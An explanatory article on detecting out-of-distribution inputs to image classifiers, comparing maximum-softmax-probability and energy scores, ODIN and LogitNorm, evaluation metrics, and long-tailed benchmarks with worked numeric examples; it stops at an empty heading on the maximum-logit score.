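# Softmax and energy scores for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and their reliability under imbalanced training

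## What is out-of-distribution detection, and how is it measured?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that do not come from the distribution a machine-learning model was trained on. Inputs that do come from it are called in-distribution (ID). Image classifiers need OOD detection because they have no output for "none of these". A network trained to tell cats, dogs and trucks apart will label a photograph of a mushroom as one of the three, often with a high probability. In work on image classifiers, OOD inputs mostly belong to none of the known classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark suite for OOD detectors, counts a blurred photograph of a dog as ID because it still shows a dog.

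*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) compares OOD detection with three related problems. The closest is open-set recognition, which usually takes its unknown inputs from classes held out of the same dataset, while OOD detection tends to take them from a different dataset. Novelty detection treats all normal data as a single class. Anomaly detection uses no labels and tolerates some abnormal examples in the training set.

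### From an image to class probabilities

An image classifier uses a stack of layers to turn the pixels into a list of numbers called features. A final layer then turns the features into one number per class, called a logit. For each class, it multiplies each feature by a weight learned in training and adds up the products, plus a constant (zero in this example). Suppose a toy network has only two features, and a picture of a cat gives them the values 2 and 1. With weights of 2 and 0 for "cat", the cat logit is 2×2 + 0×1 = 4. Weights of 0.5 and 1 for "dog" give a logit of 2, and weights of −0.5 and 1 for "truck" give 0.

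Logits can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit $z_k$ and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 63, so the probabilities are 0.867 for cat, 0.117 for dog and 0.016 for truck. Only the differences between the logits affect the probabilities, so logits of 14, 12 and 10 would give the same result. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) points out that the exponential also makes the output sensitive to small changes in the logits. For example, raising the cat logit from 4 to 5 reduces the combined probability of the other two classes from 13% to 5%.

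Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is $-\log p_y$, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class $y$. The loss is 0.14 for the cat picture, and would be 2.14 for the same output on a picture labelled "dog". The loss shrinks as the correct logit rises relative to the others but never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap even on pictures the network already gets right. The loss has no term for mushrooms. If the mushroom produces logits of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6, the probabilities are 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24, and the network classifies it as "cat".

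### A score and a threshold

A detector adds to the classifier a score $S(x)$ for each input $x$ and a threshold $\lambda$. It accepts the input as ID if $S(x) \geq \lambda$ and flags it as OOD otherwise. (Zhang and colleagues use the opposite sign, so high values mean OOD.) Since nobody knows in advance what OOD inputs will look like, people usually set the threshold by scoring some held-out ID images and picking the value that 95% of them reach.

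The maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest of the class probabilities, is one such score. The energy score is another, and it combines all the logits into a single number. Both are post-hoc, meaning that anyone with the trained network can compute them without changing its weights. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, claim the same property for their detector ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the input.

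Outlier exposure fine-tunes the classifier on a large collection of extra images so that its probabilities for them become nearly uniform (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018, *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*). One can still compute the maximum softmax probability (MSP) from the fine-tuned network, but the results don't show how well the MSP performs on an ordinary network.

### AUROC, AUPR and FPR95

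Accuracy is a poor yardstick for a detector. If 20 of 25 inputs are ID, a detector that accepts everything is right 80% of the time and has caught nothing. The standard measures look at how the two groups of scores overlap. Here is an invented set, sorted from high to low:

| Group | Scores |
|---|---|
| ID (20 inputs) | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.68, 0.62, 0.55, 0.40 |
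| OOD (5 inputs) | 0.89, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.35 |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves. More simply, it is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, an interpretation Hendrycks and Gimpel also use. We can therefore calculate it by counting pairs. Of the twenty ID scores, ten are above the OOD score of 0.89, sixteen are above 0.70, eighteen are above 0.60, nineteen are above 0.45, and all twenty are above 0.35. The ID input scores higher in 83 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

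FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Here, a threshold of 0.55 accepts nineteen of the twenty ID inputs and three of the five OOD inputs, so the FPR95 is 60%. This makes the detector look much worse than its AUROC does. The FPR95 also depends on the few lowest-scoring ID inputs. If the ID input at 0.55 had scored 0.44 instead, the AUROC would fall by one point, to 82%, while the FPR95 would rise to 80%.

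Published FPR95 figures need care because two conventions share the name. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define it as above. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich instead measure the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. So do Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), who compared detectors on balanced and long-tailed training sets in *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*. With the invented scores, catching at least 95% of the five OOD inputs means catching all five. This also flags the ten ID inputs that score below 0.89, so the FPR95 is 50%, compared with 60% under the first convention. The AUROC is the same under both.

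AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how common OOD inputs are. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. Ranked from the lowest score up, the OOD inputs are at positions 1, 3, 5, 8 and 15, where precision is 1/1, 2/3, 3/5, 4/8 and 5/15. The AUPR is the average of these values, 62%, against roughly 20% for guessing. If the test contained ten copies of every ID input, the AUROC would stay at 83% but the AUPR would fall to 29%. AUPR values are therefore comparable only between tests with the same proportion of OOD inputs.

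### Long-tailed training sets

The usual benchmarks use training sets with equal numbers of images per class. Real datasets are seldom this balanced. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives fraudulent transactions, rare diseases and defective products as examples of classes with few records. A training set is long-tailed when a few classes, the head, hold most of the examples and many classes, the tail, hold few each. The imbalance ratio $\rho$ is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. The class prior is a class's share of the training set.

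Researchers mostly make their long-tailed sets by throwing images away. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training and 1,000 test images per class. Its long-tailed version, CIFAR10-LT, goes back to *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (2019). The class sizes fall exponentially. In the notation of Yuan (2026), in *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification*, class $k$ of $K$ keeps

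$$n_k = n_1 \, \rho^{-(k-1)/(K-1)}$$

images. With ten classes and a ratio of 100, each class is about 0.6 times the size of the one before. Wang and colleagues note that the classes run in alphabetical order, so airplanes are the most common and trucks the rarest:

| Class | Training images | Class prior |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 5,000 | 40.3% |
| Automobile | 2,997 | 24.2% |
| Bird | 1,796 | 14.5% |
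| Cat | 1,077 | 8.7% |
| Deer | 645 | 5.2% |
| Dog | 387 | 3.1% |
| Frog | 232 | 1.9% |
| Horse | 139 | 1.1% |
| Ship | 83 | 0.7% |
| Truck | 50 | 0.4% |

The sizes add up to 12,406, which matches the total given by Lee and Lee (2023), in *[Re] Pure Noise to the Rescue of Insufficient Data*. The border between head and tail is not fixed. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) defines the head of CIFAR10-LT as its three largest classes and the tail as its three smallest.

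The priors matter because they weight the training loss. Yuan writes the average cross-entropy as a sum of per-class losses, each multiplied by its class prior. Lowering the loss on airplanes therefore counts a hundred times as much as lowering the loss on trucks by the same amount.

The test set stays balanced, as *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2019) specifies for its version. Horses, ships and trucks make up 2% of the training images but 30% of the ID test images. FPR95 allows a detector to reject only 5% of ID inputs, so it cannot reject all the images from these classes.

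Several versions of CIFAR10-LT are in use, and they contain partly different images. Lee and Lee compared three versions and found that about a quarter of the images in each were unique to it. Ordinary training reached 78.4%, 79.3% or 81.2% accuracy depending on the version, so a gap of a point or two between papers may come entirely from the choice of version.

CIFAR100-LT applies the same recipe to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 500 training images. At ratio 100, the largest class keeps all 500 images and the smallest keeps 5, leaving 10,847 in total. Networks train on small random batches, and Yuan calculates that with 128 images per batch, the smallest class is absent from about 94% of them. ImageNet-LT is larger and more imbalanced. *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (2019) draws its class sizes from a Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy imbalance,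 with 1,280 images in the largest of 1,000 classes and 5 in the smallest, a ratio of 256. The training set has 115,846 images according to *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2020), and the test set is again balanced, with 50 images per class.

### The OOD test sets

For the unfamiliar inputs, researchers borrow other public datasets. These are the six that Yang and colleagues use against CIFAR-10, and that Wang and colleagues use against CIFAR10-LT:

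| Test set | Content | Images counted as OOD | Images moved to ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | surfaces and patterns | 5,640 | 0 |
| SVHN | street numbers | 26,032 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | objects | 10,000 | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | objects | 8,793 | 1,207 |
| LSUN | scenes | 9,998 | 2 |
| Places365 | scenes | 35,195 | 1,305 |

When the known classes come from CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 replaces it in the list of out-of-distribution test sets. For ImageNet-LT, Wang and colleagues built their own test set, ImageNet-1k-OOD, which has 50,000 images from 1,000 other classes.

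The sets differ a good deal in difficulty. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark suite, distinguishes near-OOD from far-OOD images. Near-OOD images differ from the ID images only in what they depict, while far-OOD images also look like a different kind of picture. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are near-OOD for CIFAR-10. For example, CIFAR-100's pickup trucks count as OOD even though CIFAR-10 has classes for automobiles and trucks. House numbers, textures and scenes are far-OOD. Four of the six sets are far-OOD and therefore easier, so an average over all six can hide poor results on the two near-OOD sets.

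The table's last column is there because some borrowed images are not OOD. Tiny ImageNet contains golden retrievers and Persian cats, and CIFAR-10 has classes for dogs and cats. Researchers used to count one dataset as ID and all others as OOD, which penalized a detector for accepting a retriever and rewarded it for picking up low-level differences between the image sources. Yang and colleagues checked the sets by class and then image by image, and moved images that showed a known class to the ID side. They call the result SC-OOD, for "semantically coherent". Under SC-OOD, with CIFAR-10 as ID and Tiny ImageNet as OOD, ODIN's FPR95 rose from 0.46% to 55.0%, and its AUROC fell from 99.8% to 88.8%.

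Much of that jump in FPR95 could result from how the metric is calculated. The moved images make up 11% of the enlarged ID set, and FPR95 is measured at the threshold where the detector rejects only 5% of ID images. A detector that separates images by source must therefore lower its threshold until it accepts about 54% of the moved images, and it will then accept roughly the same share of the remaining Tiny ImageNet images. By the same reasoning, AUROC would fall only to about 94%, so this effect does not explain the whole decline.

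SC-OOD remains in use. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector developed for it. Zhang and colleagues instead delete the overlapping images, 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365, so the detector does not have to recognise a known class in images from another source. Scores on their benchmark are not directly comparable with scores on SC-OOD, even for the same detector on the same network.

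## Why does a low softmax probability signal an unfamiliar input?

Dividing the softmax through by $e^{z_m}$, where $m$ is the predicted class, shows how the maximum softmax probability (MSP) depends on the gaps between the logits:

$$\text{MSP} = \max_k p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq m} e^{-(z_m - z_j)}}$$

The MSP is high when the largest logit is well above all the others and low when at least one other is close to it. The toy network assigns the cat picture an MSP of 0.867 and the mushroom 0.44, so any threshold between these values separates them.

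*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) explains why unfamiliar images tend to have a lower MSP. A network learns features that distinguish its own classes. An image of something else mostly lacks those features, or has them in unusual combinations, so the features are weaker and the gaps between the logits are smaller. Halving the cat picture's features, from 2 and 1 to 1 and 0.5, halves its logits to 2, 1 and 0 and lowers its MSP to 0.665. The training loss doesn't guarantee this behaviour, so the case for the MSP rests mainly on experiments.

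### The 2016 experiments

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the MSP as a baseline for later detectors. They argued that this probability is a poor measure of confidence but still tends to be lower for OOD inputs than for correctly classified ID inputs. A detector needs only the second property, because AUROC depends on the order of the scores, not their size.

They trained a small fully connected network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a wide residual network on each of the CIFAR sets. For OOD images they used scene photographs (SUN), characters from other alphabets (Omniglot), characters in various typefaces (notMNIST) and random noise. They also trained text classifiers. This is a selection of their results:

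| Training data | OOD inputs | AUROC | Mean MSP of OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% |
| MNIST | Omniglot | 96% | 86% |
| MNIST | notMNIST | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 75% | 65% |
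| Newspaper text | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Newspaper text | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |

The text results varied a lot. A classifier trained on 40 news topics reached 95% when tested against 12 topics left out of training, far better than the newsgroup classifier. The 61% for weblogs comes from a network that labels each word with its part of speech. Weblogs use the same parts of speech as the training data, and Hendrycks and Gimpel mark these examples as atypically close to that data, so the score had little difference to detect.

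Their speech experiments, which added background noise such as trains and restaurants to recordings, give a better idea of what the MSP responds to. The noise more than doubled one recogniser's errors, and its MSP separated clean from noisy speech with an AUROC of at least 98% for every type of noise. A second network's error rate barely rose, from 29.7% on clean speech to 30.4% on distorted speech, and its AUROC was as low as 68%. The MSP drops when an input makes the known classes hard to tell apart, so an unfamiliar input that doesn't do this can pass as ID.

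These results are from 2016 and come from older networks. On newer image benchmarks, *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs between 76% and 91% for the MSP. The MSP remains a standard baseline, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still includes it.

### Overconfidence

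The last column of the table shows why nobody should read the MSP as confidence. The digit classifier gave pure noise an average probability of 91%. It doesn't take much to produce such a number. Suppose nine of the ten logits are equal and the tenth is higher. The MSP then depends on the size of the lead:

| Lead of the largest logit | MSP |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 4.5 | 91% |
| 7 | 99% |

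The AUROC for noise was still 90%, because most real digits scored even higher. The detector has to separate digits from noise within a narrow range of scores near the top of the scale.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the problem can get arbitrarily bad. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive values alone. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a fixed linear function of the input. Now take an input $x$ and multiply all its values by a growing number $\alpha$. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the scaled input eventually enters one region and stays there. From that point on, the gap between two logits is

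$$z_m - z_j = \alpha\,(v_m - v_j)\cdot x + (a_m - a_j)$$

where $v$ and $a$ are the constants for each class in that region. The gap between the largest logit and any other grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the MSP approaches 1.

The proof requires that no two classes have the same $v$ within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a trained network. It also excludes a negligible set of directions. The important condition is that inputs can grow without limit, which images don't meet because pixel values are bounded. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover Hendrycks and Gimpel's image classifiers, which used a smooth alternative to ReLU. For the networks it does cover, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) offers an algorithm that provably keeps confidence from becoming arbitrarily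 high.

Hein and colleagues tested whether the effect also occurs with valid images. They brightened random noise until a classifier was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10, then clipped the pixels back to the valid range. On all four datasets, at least 98.7% of the clipped images still had an MSP above 95%. They also searched near each noise image for a version that gave high confidence. For CIFAR-10, this raised the average MSP from 0.825 to 1.000 and cut the AUROC from 83% to 3.5%, so the altered noise nearly always scored higher than real photographs.

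Images that defeat the MSP are therefore easy to construct, but Pearce and colleagues argue that the theorem is a poor guide to ordinary unfamiliar photographs, which are not magnified training images. They trained networks on five image sets and tested each against the other four. The entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is closely related to the MSP, reached an average AUROC of 88.4%. A score that estimated how common an image's features were in training reached 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to overconfident extrapolation and to overlap among the known classes. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points below a perfect score to unfamiliar images whose features coincide with those of known ones, which no score computed from the final features can fix. This split depends on the accuracy of their estimate of feature density, but it suggests that overconfidence far from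 the training data is the smaller problem on these benchmarks.

### What the softmax discards

Since only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, the softmax discards their overall level. A constant $c$ added to every logit cancels out:

$$\frac{e^{z_k + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^c e^{z_k}}{e^c \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_k$$

The following three inputs therefore have identical probabilities, even though their logits are at very different levels:

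| Logits | Sum of exponentials | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 63 | 0.867 |
| 1, −1, −3 | 3.1 | 0.867 |
| −6, −8, −10 | 0.003 | 0.867 |

If the last input were a mushroom and produced low logits for every class, the MSP would not reflect how low they were overall. The energy score also depends on the logits' overall level.

The level of the logits also can't be recovered from the probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) note in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the softmax is not invertible. For all three inputs in the table, the logarithms of the probabilities are −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14, which preserve the differences between the logits but not their original level. A user who receives only probabilities can therefore compute the MSP but not the energy score.

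### Temperature scaling and ODIN

The first well-known repair keeps the softmax but divides the logits by a number $T$, the temperature:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommends temperature scaling for calibration, which means adjusting probabilities so that predictions given 80% probability are correct about 80% of the time. A high temperature pushes all the probabilities towards equality and a low one pushes the largest towards 1, but neither changes the predicted class.

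However, the ranking of different inputs can change, and detection depends on that ranking. Suppose the toy network gives a dog picture logits of 5 for "dog", 4 for "cat" and −3 for "truck", and gives a chair picture logits of 3, 1 and 1.

| Temperature | MSP of dog (ID) | MSP of chair (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.787 |
| 10 | 0.425 | 0.379 |
| 1,000 | 0.3343 | 0.3338 |

At temperature 1 the dog scores lower than the chair because "cat" is a close second. At higher temperatures, "truck" counts for more. Liang and colleagues, who introduced ODIN, show that for large $T$ and $N$ classes

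$$\text{MSP}(T) \approx \frac{1}{N - \frac{1}{T}\sum_j (z_m - z_j)}$$

so the ranking depends on the average lead of the largest logit over all the others. This average is 4.5 for the dog and 2 for the chair. They found the same pattern in a real network, where a dog's logit was close to the cat's but far above those for vehicles. Temperatures above 100 brought little further improvement. Salehi and colleagues describe a high temperature as bringing the score back to logit space. It brings back only the differences, though, and the overall level stays lost at any temperature.

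ODIN's other step shifts each pixel of the image by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that would raise the logarithm of the MSP. The detector then uses the network's MSP for the altered image. To a first approximation, the logarithm rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of its absolute slopes with respect to the pixels. Liang and colleagues found that these slopes tend to be steeper for ID images than for OOD images with the same MSP, so the step makes the two groups easier to separate.

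ODIN's gains were large on some tests. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures as OOD inputs, the FPR95 fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. For a wide residual network on the same test, it fell only from 38.9% to 23.4%. When the DenseNet was trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and the other 20 were used as OOD inputs, ODIN barely lowered the FPR95, from 84.1% to 81.1%.

The tuning also favoured ODIN. Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ for each OOD dataset using 1,000 images held out from that dataset, which a deployed detector would not have. Zhang and colleagues argue that this practice leads to overoptimistic results, and *Generalized ODIN* (2020) replaces it with a search for $\varepsilon$ that needs no OOD images. Liang and colleagues had already argued that the choice of tuning images seems unimportant. But Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating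 Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, got mixed results with fixed settings. On CIFAR-10, ODIN improved the average FPR95 from 49.5% to 40.3% but lowered the AUROC from 91.6% to 87.2%.

### Logit normalisation

Wei and colleagues tackle overconfidence during training instead. Ordinary training can keep widening the gaps between the logits just by scaling all of them up. In their CIFAR-10 network, the length of the logit vector, $\lVert z \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_k z_k^2}$, averaged 12.8 for ID images and 10.9 for house numbers from SVHN. Both are long enough for very high probabilities. Their method, LogitNorm, divides by the length inside the loss:

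$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_y/(\tau \lVert z \rVert)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/(\tau \lVert z \rVert)}}$$

Here $y$ is the correct class and $\tau$ is a constant, set to 0.04 for CIFAR-10. Doubling all the logits no longer changes the loss, so training can reduce the loss only by changing the logits' sizes relative to one another.

After training, the detector computes the MSP from the ordinary logits. The logit vectors had an average length of 1.48 for ID images and 0.49 for SVHN images, a much larger relative difference than before. In one example, the MSP fell from 1.0 to 0.66 for an ID image and from 1.0 to 0.14 for an OOD image. Across six OOD sets, the average FPR95 fell from 49.5% to 15.7% for CIFAR-10 and from 79.8% to 58.5% for CIFAR-100. Penalising long logit vectors instead shortened them for ID and OOD images alike, and the FPR95 rose to 57.6%.

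The resulting probabilities are even worse as a measure of confidence, but they are now too low. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 67 percentage points, compared with 3 for ordinary training. Using a suitable temperature reduced the gap to 0.4 points.

LogitNorm requires retraining, so its results do not describe the MSP on an ordinary classifier. It also helps less with near-OOD images. Ding and colleagues compared the two with their own variant, ELogitNorm, which divides the logits by the average distance between an image's features and the boundaries of its predicted class. These are the AUROCs of the MSP under each kind of training:

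| Training set | OOD group | Ordinary | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.3% | 78.5% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 77.8% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| ImageNet-1K | near | 76.0% | 74.6% | 76.9% |
| ImageNet-1K | far | 85.2% | 91.5% | 93.2% |

LogitNorm and ELogitNorm both improve far-OOD detection on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, which have 100 and 1,000 classes, near-OOD detection is slightly worse with LogitNorm than with ordinary training. ELogitNorm recovers most of that drop on CIFAR-100 and all of it on ImageNet-1K.

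## What does the energy score add?

The energy score starts from the denominator of the softmax, the sum of the exponentiated logits, and takes its logarithm:

$$-E(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

For the cat picture, with logits of 4, 2 and 0, the sum is 63 and its logarithm is 4.14. For the mushroom, with logits of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6, the sum is 7.6 and its logarithm is 2.03. Some papers use the energy $E(x)$ itself, which is low for familiar inputs. All scores here are negative energies, $-E(x)$, so a high score means ID, as it does for the MSP.

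Unlike the MSP, the negative energy depends on the overall level of the logits. Adding a constant $c$ to every logit multiplies each exponential by $e^c$, which raises the logarithm of their sum by $c$. The three inputs with an MSP of 0.867 have negative energies of 4.14, 1.14 and −5.86.

The score is never far from the largest logit $z_m$. The sum of the exponentials is at least as large as its largest term and at most $K$ times that term, where $K$ is the number of classes, so

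$$z_m \leq -E(x) \leq z_m + \log K$$

The other logits can therefore add at most 2.3 to the score with ten classes, and 6.9 with a thousand.

### Temperature and the origin of the name

The general formula includes a temperature $T$, which is 1 in the version above:

$$-E(x) = T \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$$

As $T$ approaches zero, the score approaches the largest logit. When $T$ is large, $e^{z_k/T}$ is close to $1 + z_k/T$, and the score is close to $T \log K + \bar{z}$, where $\bar{z}$ is the average logit. The first term is the same for every input, so the ranking depends only on the average logit.

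High temperatures helped ODIN, but Liu, Owens and colleagues found in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) that such temperatures make the energy score worse. The FPR95 rose as they increased $T$ from 1 to 1,000, so they recommend leaving it at 1. At a high temperature, ODIN ranks inputs by how far the largest logit exceeds the others, while the energy score ranks them by the average logit, which carries little information. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that ID and OOD inputs often have similar average logits. The training loss does little to make these averages differ, because its derivatives with respect to the logits add up to zero: the upward push on the correct logit equals the combined downward push on the others.

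The word "energy" comes from physics, by way of a family of machine-learning models. An energy-based model assigns a number, the energy, to each combination of an input and a possible output. Its prediction is the output with the lowest energy, as LeCun (2006), in *Tutorial NIPS 2006*, describes. The Gibbs distribution from statistical physics turns such energies into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-E(x,y)/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{-E(x,k)/T}}$$

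If the energy of an image $x$ with label $y$ is defined as minus the logit for that label, $E(x,y) = -z_y$, then the Boltzmann distribution over labels at temperature $T$ is the softmax of the logits divided by $T$. Physicists call the softmax's denominator the partition function, and $-T$ times its logarithm the Helmholtz free energy. The energy score is this free energy, which depends on the image but not on any one label.

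Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues had already reinterpreted an ordinary classifier this way in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019), but they changed its training to use the idea. Liu and colleagues showed that the score also works on a classifier with ordinary training, and argued that it tracks the density of the inputs.

### How the MSP and the energy are related

Taking the logarithm of the MSP gives a simple identity at temperature 1:

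$$\log \text{MSP} = z_m - \log \sum_k e^{z_k} = z_m + E(x)$$

For the cat picture, this is 4 − 4.14 = −0.14, the logarithm of 0.867.

An ID input's largest logit tends to be high, which raises the MSP. But the negative energy closely follows the largest logit, so $E(x)$ is low for the same input and lowers the MSP by almost as much. The MSP therefore depends only on the small difference between the largest logit and the negative energy.

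Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two images scored by a CIFAR-10 network. The identity also gives the largest logit of each:

| | CIFAR-10 image (ID) | SVHN image (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Negative energy | 11.19 | 7.11 |
| Largest logit | 11.19 | 7.10 |

The ID image's largest logit is 4.09 higher than the OOD image's, and its energy is 4.08 lower. These differences almost cancel in the MSP, whose logarithm is about 0.01 higher for the ID image.

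Both scores put the two images in the right order, so the example is less decisive than it looks. The energy score only places them further apart, and AUROC and FPR95 don't measure that. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, consider this a flaw in the metrics, since a wide gap leaves more room for error in choosing a threshold. However, rescaling a score can also widen the gap. For example, converting the MSP to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, spreads out the values near 1 without changing the order of any two inputs.

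The energy score can improve on the MSP in these metrics only by ranking inputs in a different order. In the temperature example, the dog's logits were 5, 4 and −3, and the chair's were 3, 1 and 1. The MSP ranked the chair higher. The negative energies are 5.31 for the dog and 3.24 for the chair, so the energy score correctly ranks the dog higher.

The energy score does this by not penalising the dog's high "cat" logit. A second high logit actually raises the score. For example, logits of 5, 5 and 0 give a negative energy of 5.70, compared with 5.01 for 5, 0 and 0. This helps with known images that resemble two classes, but it also makes unfamiliar ones more likely to pass as ID.

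### The 2020 experiments

Liu and colleagues took a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and, without changing its weights, computed both scores on six sets of OOD images. LSUN-Crop contains cropped scenes from LSUN, LSUN-Resize contains resized ones, and iSUN is another collection of scenes.

| OOD set | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.28% | 52.79% | 88.50% | 85.22% |
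| SVHN | 48.49% | 35.59% | 91.89% | 90.96% |
| Places365 | 59.48% | 40.14% | 88.20% | 89.89% |
| LSUN-Crop | 30.80% | 8.26% | 95.65% | 98.35% |
| LSUN-Resize | 52.15% | 27.58% | 91.37% | 94.24% |
| iSUN | 56.03% | 33.68% | 89.83% | 92.62% |
| Average | 51.04% | 33.01% | 90.90% | 91.88% |

At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the energy score accepted about a third fewer OOD images than the MSP. Its average AUROC was only one point higher, though, and the MSP had the higher AUROC on Textures and on SVHN, the source of the OOD image in the example above.

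All six sets are far-OOD. Zhang and colleagues exclude one of them, LSUN-Resize, from their benchmark because artifacts from the resizing make its images trivial to detect. Without LSUN-Resize, the average FPR95 still falls from 50.8% to 34.1%, so that set doesn't explain the gain here.

FPR95 and AUROC can disagree because FPR95 uses a single threshold, while AUROC covers all thresholds. Suppose two detectors each score 20 ID and 10 OOD inputs. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, detector A accepts six OOD inputs, each of which outscores only two ID inputs. Detector B accepts three, each of which outscores ten ID inputs. For both detectors, the remaining OOD inputs score below every ID input. B accepts fewer OOD inputs, so its FPR95 is better (30% against 60%), but those it accepts outscore more ID inputs, so its AUROC is worse (85% against 94%).

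Something similar must have happened on Textures. AUROC equals 100% minus the average share of OOD images accepted, taken over all ID acceptance rates from 0% to 100%. Rates above 95% make up a twentieth of that range and could account for at most 2 of the 3.3 points by which the energy score trails. The rest must come from stricter thresholds, where the energy score accepts more textures than the MSP does, evidently because some textures produce very large logits.

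The choice of FPR95 convention therefore strongly affects this comparison. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) lists an average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 of 37.2% for the MSP and 48.2% for the energy score, the reverse of the 2020 order. Its AUROCs match those of Zhang and colleagues, so it probably also uses their convention of setting the threshold to catch 95% of OOD images. Catching that many requires a strict threshold, and a few OOD images with very large logits can push it even higher. The 2020 and 2024 studies also used different networks and OOD sets, so the convention may not explain the whole reversal.

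With other training sets, the 2020 improvements in FPR95 were smaller. For a network trained on SVHN, the average FPR95 fell from 22.5% to 13.8% and the AUROC rose from 96.3% to 97.2%. For one trained on CIFAR-100, the FPR95 fell from 80.4% to 73.6%, but the AUROC rose from 75.5% to 79.6%, a larger gain than on CIFAR-10. Most of the CIFAR-100 improvement in FPR95 came from LSUN-Crop, where it dropped from 66.5% to 35.3%. On the other five test sets, the average fell only from 83.2% to 81.3%.

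### The maximum-logit score

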